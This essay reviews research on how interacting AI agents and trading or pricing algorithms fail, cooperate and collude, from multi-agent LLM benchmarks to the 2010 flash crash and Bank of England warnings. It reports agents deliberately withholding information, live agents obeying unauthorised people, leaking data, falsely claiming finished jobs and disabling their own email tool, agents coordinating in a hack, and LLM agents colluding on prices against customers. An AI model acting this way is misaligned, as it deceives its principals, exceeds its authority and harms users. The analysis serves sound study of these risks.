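Cooperation is easiest in a team that one person sets up to do one job. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, annotated more than 1,600 records of such teams in seven popular software frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They found 14 types of failure and sorted them into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share in an earlier count of just over 200 records: 41.8% of failures came from how people had specified the system, 36.9% from misalignment between the agents, and 21.3% from poor checking of the result.

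Only the second group is clearly a multi-agent failure in the sense used here, since a single agent can also fail because its task is badly specified. Cemri and colleagues concluded that improvements in the underlying models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even an organization of capable people can fail if it is badly organized. That may well be right, but the shares can't establish it, because they measure how failures divide among types and not how often teams fail. If a better model halved every kind of failure, the shares would stay the same.

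A more direct test comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied the leaderboards). They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of practical tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same total computing budget:

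- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- Decentralized: the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- Centralized: one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Hybrid: one agent is in charge, but the others can also talk among themselves.

The best-known result is that independent teams multiply errors by 17.2 relative to a single agent, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the text that agents produced along the way, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the risk of a wrong answer. They put the corresponding ratio for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

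Their average success rates suggest that even this is too high for teams that communicate. A single agent completed 46.6% of tasks, while decentralized, centralized and hybrid teams completed 47.7%, 46.3% and 45.2%, so these teams failed about as often as one agent did. Independent teams, whose work goes unchecked, completed 37.0%. They failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, which is far less than 17 times.

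Kim and colleagues found that performance rose in a roughly straight line with a model's general capability, whatever the team's structure, but the advantage of having a team shrank. Once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make the result worse, because messages used up computing budget and there was less left to gain. Of all their findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical checks.

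On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, teams of agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, centralized teams did 81% better than a single agent.

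A company with a good enough model may have less reason to build a team of agents, which would reduce its exposure to multi-agent failures. But this applies only where one owner decides how many agents to use. A seller's pricing agent will still interact with its rivals' agents, however good it becomes.

The low error factor for centralized teams also depends on what the central agent does. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that mistakes reached almost every agent quickly in teams that work through a hub, and more slowly in decentralized teams. Kim and colleagues found the reverse order, probably because their central agent checked the work it received, whereas a hub that only passes work on sends each mistake to every agent. In the model behind *From Spark to Fire*, an error grows at first if it passes between agents faster than they correct it, much as a cascade grows when the branching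 ratio is above one. More capable agents would presumably correct more errors, but their own mistakes might also be more convincing to other agents.

### When helping costs nothing

The cleanest comparison of weaker and stronger models is *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), which measured whether agents cooperated when they had no reason not to.

Ten copies of the same model played for 20 rounds. Together they held 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks that needed several of those pieces. A public directory listed who held what. An agent could ask for any piece and send any piece it held, at no cost, and it kept a copy of whatever it sent. Every agent's instructions were to maximize the whole group's revenue. The obvious best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is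 complete. A simple program that did this completed an average of 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so they mainly had to decide whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

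| Model | Normal game | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |

Results from the normal game support both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the weaker Flash model, but o3 did far worse than o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between performance and a general capability rating was 0.16. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. With only eight models, though, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong trend in either direction.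 Also, none of the eight is a leading model in late 2026.

The other two columns largely separate competence from willingness to help. When the system answered all requests, the game tested only competence, and the stronger models did clearly better. GPT-5-mini reached 95%, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89%, compared with 26% for Flash. When the system made the requests, the result depended mostly on willingness to help, and the developer seemed to matter more than capability. Both Google models scored above 85%, and all four OpenAI models scored about 30% or less.

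Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to deliberate withholding of information. The evidence is good for o3, which did badly whenever it had to answer requests and almost perfectly when it didn't. It is weaker for o3-mini, which truthfully answered 95% of the requests it received in the normal game. O3-mini completed 50% of the possible tasks in that game but only 17% when the system took over the requests, which should have made the game easier. Perhaps the many automatic requests confused it. The researchers also analysed 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote before acting, and found agents explicitly deciding to withhold information, though they concede that a model may write such notes to rationalize a choice.

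Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and a 10% bonus for sharing truthfully got the unwilling models to share. So a developer who finds this problem in testing can probably fix much of it with small changes.

### When agents compete for a resource

Cooperation is harder when it costs something. The standard example is a public goods game, in which each player can keep a coin or put it into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the pot doubles. Each player ends up with 2 coins if everybody contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gets back only half of that coin in a group of 4, and about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Each player therefore does better by keeping the coin, whatever the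 others do, and the incentive to keep it grows with the size of the group.

Better reasoning can make agents cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in a public goods game where agents could choose to join an institution that punished free-riders at a cost. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while traditional models sustained it more often. A plausible explanation is that reasoning models work out that free-riding pays, while the others repeat the helpful behaviour they learned in training. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also notes that smaller models often took too much in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as a fishery. Both results can be right, because an agent needs some foresight to see that a fishery will collapse, but with enough foresight it can also see that others might preserve the fishery without its help.

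Better memory can have a similar effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model had access to in games of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history of one round and 25% with a history of 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated at every history length.

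*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also found that difference between developers. Models from all developers had become similarly good at competitive games, but four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3%. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, its generation or whether it could reason at length. There may therefore be no general trend with capability in these games, because a developer can change how willing its next model is to cooperate.

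Users' choices also affect whether agents cooperate. Willis and colleagues asked three small current models to write strategies for several such games, some meant to serve the group and some selfish. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned more. In larger groups, the users drifted towards selfish strategies that left everybody worse off. A developer that trains a cooperative model cannot prevent this if its customers ask for a selfish strategy or switch to a rival. The study didn't compare weaker and stronger models, so it doesn't show what capability does by itself.

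### Clever agents in the same queue

Agents can also crowd a resource without trying to exploit each other. Suppose ten agents must choose between two services that can each handle five. An even split serves all ten. If each agent chooses by coin toss, an average of about 8.8 get served. If all ten reason that the first service is slightly better and choose it, only five get served, so better reasoning doesn't help if every agent reaches the same conclusion.

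*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found this pattern in language models. The agents received only correct information about the newly available capacity but still left part of it unused because too many of them made the same choice. Showing them how many others were competing did not remove the problem. They lacked a way to divide the options among themselves, which a designer or a simple booking system could provide.

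*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) supports the broader claim in its title with an experiment in which seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource. Agents who tried to use it won the round if it could serve everyone who tried; otherwise, those who held back won. Johnson compared a very simple group with groups to which he had added learning, a mixture of different models and the ability to form factions. These more sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve well over half of the agents, but they did worse than the simple group when it could serve fewer than half. When it could serve only one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds.

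The title claims more than this experiment can show. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and "sophistication" meant how Johnson combined them, not how intelligent they were. His simple agents also had an advantage. Each tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, a sensible rate that a designer would have to supply. With seven agents and one place, agents following this rule overload the resource in only about 26% of rounds. So the result mainly shows that a good rule supplied from outside can beat learning. It doesn't show whether better learners do worse.

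Johnson reports a more direct comparison by Mori and colleagues, who put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game and found that larger, more capable models did worse. That is evidence for Manheim's side, although Johnson gives no figures.

Scarcity also mattered when agents could make their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery and could fine each other for excessive catches, move resources between members or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. Longer reasoning and a stock of resources saved in advance each restored part of it. Together with GovSim, this suggests that reasoning helps most when some arrangement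 could sustain everyone and the agents only have to find it.

### Two weeks with live agents

All of these experiments are games or benchmarks with fixed rules. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Manheim, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. Six agents ran on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory, permission to run commands and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and shared one Discord server. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, gave them jobs and tried to trick them.

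The eleven documented failures include agents that obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, used up resources in loops and reported that they had finished jobs when they hadn't. One agent that was trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its own email program and did not properly verify that the information was gone.

Many of these are failures of a single agent dealing with people. Others passed between agents, such as the spread of unsafe practices and of libellous claims within the agents' community. Contact between agents sometimes helped, too. Shapira and colleagues list, among the attacks that failed, one in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests.

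*Agents of Chaos* shows that such failures happen with good recent models in a realistic setting. It can't show how often they happen, because the researchers looked for failures and reported the instructive ones. Nor can it show a trend, since there was no weaker model for comparison and the two models ran on separate servers with different owners and visitors. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. If later agents take more initiative, their exposure to failure and the kinds of failure could both change a good deal.

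### From miscoordination to collusion

These results make more sense if we separate the ability to cooperate from the willingness to do so. In the experiments that best isolate ability, more capable agents are better able to cooperate. Willingness varies widely between agents from different developers and can fall when agents reason or remember more. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become rarer as agents improve, and the results on ability fit this, apart from the crowding problem.

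But agents can use the same ability against the people they work for. To collude, they must find a common interest, predict each other and stick to a plan, all of which they also need for honest teamwork. Agents too clumsy to clear a road for an ambulance are probably too clumsy to organize a complicated fraud. (Simple forms of collusion may need much less skill, as pricing programs suggest.)

A made-up example shows how this could affect the total. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 joint tasks and always try to cooperate. In 900 of the tasks, cooperation serves their users, and in the other 100 the agents could gain by cooperating against their users. Weak agents succeed at cooperating 60% of the time, so they miscoordinate in 360 tasks and collude in 60. Strong agents succeed 95% of the time, so they miscoordinate in 45 and collude in 95. Failures drop from 420 to 140, but collusion rises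 by more than half. If one case of collusion does as much harm as ten of miscoordination, total harm rises slightly, from 960 units to 995.

This result depends on the assumption that the agents always try to collude. If developers got the strong agents to refuse half of the opportunities, there would be about 48 cases, fewer than among the weak agents, and the total harm would fall to 520. So the direction of the trend depends less on how capable agents become than on whether developers can teach them when not to cooperate. The games described above hardly test this. Most count cooperation with other agents as good, so a model might score well because it helps any agent that asks, including one that proposes to deceive a user.

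In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to work separately coordinated in large numbers during a multi-day hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the evaluation organization METR. Greenblatt (2026) gives the number of agents as about 1,200 in his summary. The incident makes it hard to maintain that language-model agents are too disorganized to cooperate on such a scale unless people arrange it, though that was a reasonable argument before.

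The incident is much weaker evidence of how often similar incidents will happen. Developers often reduce safeguards in a test to learn what a model can do, so the behaviour they see can't be used to estimate its rate in ordinary use. But no one can assume the usual safeguards would have prevented the incident without repeating the test with them in place. A single incident also can't show whether such failures become more common as agents become more capable. Weaker agents might have failed to coordinate in the same setting, as the argument about collusion implies, but checking this would require testing older models under the same conditions.

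The agents in a test also tend to have more in common than agents in the wider economy. They come from one developer and work on similar tasks, so a plan that helps one will often help the others. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have partly opposed goals, so they would have a much harder time than two sellers' agents finding something that both could gain at somebody else's expense.

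## What have interacting algorithms done in markets so far?

Experiments can show that agents can fail together, but not how often they do so when real money is at stake. Markets offer better evidence because traders and shops have for decades used programs that react to one another without a person approving each step, and exchanges timestamp every trade. If failures grow as such programs spread, some of that growth should be visible in the records.

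Most of these programs follow fixed rules, so their record shows fairly well what happens when automated systems become faster and more numerous, but it is weak evidence for or against Manheim's claim that more sophisticated agents will trigger more failures.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

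1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in its shares. The program aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that got the job done.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts. They soon held about 3,300, which was close to the most they normally accepted.
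3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding. They were now competing with the fund for buyers, and the price dropped by about 3%.
4. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
5. Many other buyers withdrew. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth.
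6. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

In the fourth step, the fast traders' volume led the fund's program to sell more. The program used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, which usually works. But for every 100 contracts the fast traders passed among themselves, its rule required nine more sales, although nobody had become willing to hold nine more contracts. The program finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier day, the same company took more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume.

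*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared high-frequency traders' behaviour on the day of the crash with their behaviour on the three days before, and found that their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. A regulator who had tested these programs on an ordinary day would therefore have seen the same behaviour that later contributed to the crash, and would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

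People still disagree about how much blame the fund deserves. CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Such orders give other traders a false picture of supply, so if his contributed to the crash, it was partly a case of what Manheim calls input spoofing. Both accounts could be true, since false orders could have weakened a market that the loop then pushed down.

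The selling spread from futures to individual shares, where some buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades. Most investors who didn't trade that afternoon lost nothing, but people who sold near the bottom, at prices just short of the cancellation threshold, lost money.

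The crash of 1987 makes it hard to argue that crashes involving algorithms have grown steadily more severe. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day, and it took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. One contributing cause was portfolio insurance, in which large investors followed a rule to sell futures as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Computers were much slower then, and people carried out many of the orders. The crash of 2010 was far quicker, but it was smaller and did less lasting harm.

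Some famous algorithmic trading losses were failures of a single agent rather than of interaction between agents. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it had installed new software incorrectly. Its program would have sent the unwanted orders whatever its rivals did. Counting such losses as multi-agent failures overstates how often interaction causes algorithmic disasters.

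### Thousands of crashes too fast to see

A count of smaller crashes might establish a trend that a single crash can't. Neil Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very fast jumps. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a rise met the same thresholds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

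The events became more frequent below a duration of about one second, and the statistical pattern of their sizes changed. Neil Johnson and colleagues interpreted this threshold as the point where people can no longer take part and only programs react to one another. They note that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to see that her king is in check. They attribute the change to crowding, in which many programs share the few strategies that are fast enough, so many of them place the same order at the same time.

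If that is right, each of the 18,520 events is a small multi-agent failure. But a single order can also make a price jump. Suppose 300 shares are on sale at $20.00, and a few hundred more at prices up to $20.30. A buyer who orders 1,000 shares, whatever the price, will take all of them within milliseconds and move the price by 1.5%, even if no other program reacts.

Later work suggests that this is common. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed most such crashes on a type of order that American rules allow traders to send to several exchanges at once without waiting for the best price. Both explanations still involve other traders to some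 extent, since fast programs may have withdrawn their offers and left few shares on sale. Even so, the number of real interaction failures is probably much smaller than 18,520.

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) found that high-frequency traders on average trade against extreme price movements and so dampen them. This mostly holds when one share moves alone. When several shares make extreme moves together, these traders demand more liquidity than they supply. That fits the pattern of correlated failures, since traders who can easily absorb one shock may all reach their limits at once when many shocks arrive together.

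Whether these events have become more or less common since 2011 matters a great deal for the prediction, but the original count ends in February of that year. Its five years also include the 2008 financial crisis, and Braun and colleagues found that large orders, and with them fast jumps, are more likely in a crisis. A count that rose towards 2008 and fell afterwards could therefore reflect investors' nervousness rather than any change in the programs. After 2010, American regulators also introduced automatic halts for individual shares, which could reduce the number of extreme moves without making the underlying interactions safer.

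Large, sudden market moves continued. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no news that could explain it. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day and soon recovered much of the loss. These examples don't show how often such moves happen. To calculate a rate, researchers would have to apply one definition to every year, divide the count by the number of orders, and adjust for market volatility. The evidence here supports neither a steady rise nor a rise followed by a fall.

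### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Pricing programs can do harm that is harder to notice than a crash lasting minutes if they keep prices high for years. The standard demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs sold similar products in a simulated market. The only market information each program received was its own profits and the prices both had charged in the previous round.

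A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each possible price will bring in each situation, counting later rounds as well as the present one. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the table, and δ sets how heavily the program weights the next round compared with this one. The program tries many prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest entry.

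An example with made-up numbers shows how such a table can come to favour high prices. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round when both charge a high price, and δ is 0.95. Charging the high price for ever is then worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, to each seller. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 in that round. If the rival did not react, undercutting once and then returning to the high price would be worth 14 + 0.95 × 200, or 204, which is more than the 200 from never undercutting.

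Now suppose the rival responds by cutting its price too, and both then raise their prices step by step, earning 6, 7, 8 and 9 before they get back to 10. Undercutting is then worth only about 195. If α is 0.1 and the table entry for undercutting is 204, one such episode lowers it to about 203.1. Repeated episodes bring it close to 195, below the 200 for keeping the price high, and the program stops undercutting.

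Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of pricing programs that never exchanged messages and had not been told to cooperate. When the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next round, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices over the following rounds. Economists call the rival's response a punishment, although neither program intends anything. On a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, the pairs usually ended up between 70 and 90. The figure was lower with more sellers, but with four it was still above 50.

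The nearest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for those that suddenly began to change their prices more often, in smaller steps and more quickly after a rival did. Their 2020 working paper reported that margins rose by 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one used the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit with the programs needing time to learn.

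This is the best evidence that interacting programs have cost ordinary customers money. Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software only helped owners judge demand. But the researchers inferred who had the software from the prices themselves, and they could not inspect it. Prices can also rise without learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that simple rules can raise prices if one seller can react faster than another, because the slower seller has little reason to offer a discount it knows its rival will quickly match.

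In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled in November 2025. If the accusation was right, the harm came more from many landlords taking advice from the same program than from separate programs learning to cooperate. That is closer to the algorithmic monoculture that Kleinberg and Raghavan described.

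### Is the collusion real?

Economists have raised serious objections to the simulations, one of which is that the algorithms learn too slowly. Q-learning pairs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds. For two shops that changed their prices daily, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. Changing prices every minute would cut that to almost a year, during which both shops would often charge random and unprofitable prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) develop objections of this kind in *Artificial Collusion* and argue that Q-learning is a poor guide to what real pricing software would do.

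A company could avoid waiting for its pricing program to learn in the market by training it in a simulator first. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. When trained programs faced rivals they had not trained with, the high prices collapsed and the programs competed normally. Each had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. When the programs had fewer strategies to choose from, collusion continued with new rivals, because simpler strategies carried over more easily.

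The design of the program also affects prices. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The first kind tended to settle on high prices, while the second came much closer to competitive prices. This suggests that some apparent collusion is just poor learning. A program that tried a low price at a bad moment may never try it again, and two such programs will keep their prices high without any threat of punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that both genuine and spurious collusion exist, and that how the programs explore helps determine which one appears.

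Shoppers pay the same whether programs set high prices by mistake or because they have found a profitable strategy, but the cause matters for the forecast. Better programs should correct a mistake, so the problem should shrink as agents improve. If high prices are a profitable strategy, better programs should find it sooner.

Language models weaken the objection about speed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent could see past prices, sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Pairs of agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds rather than hundreds of thousands. Weaker models of the time often failed to find the best price even when they had no competitor, which suggests that an agent needs a certain level of skill before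 it can collude.

Small differences in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Both versions told the agent to aim for long-run profit, but prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their notes, and when the researchers changed the wording to reduce or increase this concern, prices changed too. A shop owner who has never heard of collusion could therefore end up with an agent that avoids competition by telling it to "maximize my long-run profit".

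However, two copies of the same model with similar instructions can coordinate about as easily as any pair of sellers could, because they behave alike and can predict each other's moves fairly well. Real rivals may use different models and give them different goals, and a shop that needs cash this month is less willing to hold a high price that pays off over a year. The simulations also usually leave out new competitors, who could undercut both sellers. It is therefore reasonable to think that language models can collude without being asked to, but the experiments give little evidence of how often they do so in actual shops.

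### Trading programs that learn the same lesson

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in a simulated stock market. Several Q-learning traders each had some information about an asset's value. A trader that buys heavily pushes the price up and reveals its information, so the traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. But each has an incentive to trade a little more than the others.

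The trading programs learned to trade cautiously in two different ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned to punish each other, trading cautiously as long as the price looked normal and aggressively after a price that suggested another program had traded aggressively. When prices were noisy, this punishment couldn't work because the programs couldn't tell from the price how the others had traded. They still earned more than they would have under competition, because aggressive trades sometimes lost money by bad luck and the programs then permanently stopped making them. Dou and colleagues call the first route artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. If their model is right, a regulator can't rely on agents being too simple or too clever to collude.

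In Dou and colleagues' market, early bad luck makes agents too timid to compete. The same flaw in learning can also cause a run on a fund. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had simulated agents decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. All the Q-learning agents withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. An agent that happens to stay invested when others leave takes a loss, avoids staying from then on, and never learns that staying is usually fine.

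Language models behaved differently in the same game. They never withdrew when the fund was sound, but when its condition was in between, some left and others stayed, and Anand and colleagues found their choices hard to predict. Replacing the other agents with language models would therefore change the type of failure, from mass withdrawals without good reason to unpredictable ones when the fund's condition is in doubt.

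That result seems to contradict the finding by Ross, So and colleagues that language models react so similarly to trading scenarios that adding more of them cannot average away their shared behaviour. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that more capable models give more consistent answers. This matters for the forecast because, although consistency is usually good in an adviser, a million investors who consult the same one will buy and sell together.

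Ross and colleagues gave each model facts about a share and asked what to do with it. In the withdrawal game, the right choice also depended on what the other agents would do, which an agent couldn't tell from the facts alone. So language models may herd when they value an asset and still fail to coordinate when they have to predict what the others will do. Both experiments were only simulations, and neither included the people and older programs that would trade against such agents in practice.

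Judging a market by its number of incidents can be misleading. In a simulation, Zheng (2026), *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent: one looked for wrong prices, one tried to manipulate the market, and one followed the crowd. The crowd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while the manipulators caused the fewest but longest. A supervisor who counted incidents would worry most about the crowd-followers, although the manipulators might do more damage.

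### Warnings about agents that react alike

Central banks are now preparing for a kind of failure that is not yet on record. In June 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the Bank's view in *Agents of change*. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond in similar ways to the same trigger, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

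In the 2010 flash crash, programs with different jobs disrupted the market together because one of them raised the trading volume that another used as its signal. Breeden's agents could do so without such a link if they responded to the same news in the same way. Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of shares, and a false report of a bank failure appears. If 50 agents respond by selling a tenth of their shares and the other 50 by buying the same amount, the orders cancel out. If 90 sell and 10 buy, the market has to absorb $8 billion of net sales. This can happen without the agents communicating, and each may have read the report sensibly.

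Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank had rejected this accusation in a letter. The Bank pointed to its simulations of herding among trading agents, which it carries out with the Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements under the name Project Logos. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers try to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding.

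Breeden described the project's aims but gave no results, so for now it is evidence only of official concern about herding. The other simulations leave open whether giving funds different models is enough to prevent a joint sale, or whether funds with different models but the same instructions would sell together anyway. This project could test that if the researchers changed one feature at a time, such as the underlying model, the instructions or the loss limit.

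In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a sharper warning that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He saw this as a new form of an old problem, in which people delegate a task to somebody whose interests differ from theirs, so he did not call for new regulations (Legal 500, 2026, *AI In Financial Services*). That comparison is more useful for understanding one agent and its owner than for understanding herding, since agents can all do exactly what their owners want and still sell at the same moment.

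The committee as a whole recognised this point. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thought agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. It also judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in functions the whole financial system depends on.

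### How much freedom financial firms give their agents

The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator, published on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI in some form, and 105 answered the full set of questions. Business Quarter gives the share of those firms that used agents at each level of autonomy. The last column converts the shares into approximate numbers of firms.

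| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within set limits | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent. Legal 500 describes the 80% slightly differently, as the share of firms with any agents, most of them in supporting roles. The figure for broad autonomy is based on about two firms, so a rise to 4% in the next survey could mean that two more firms answered yes.

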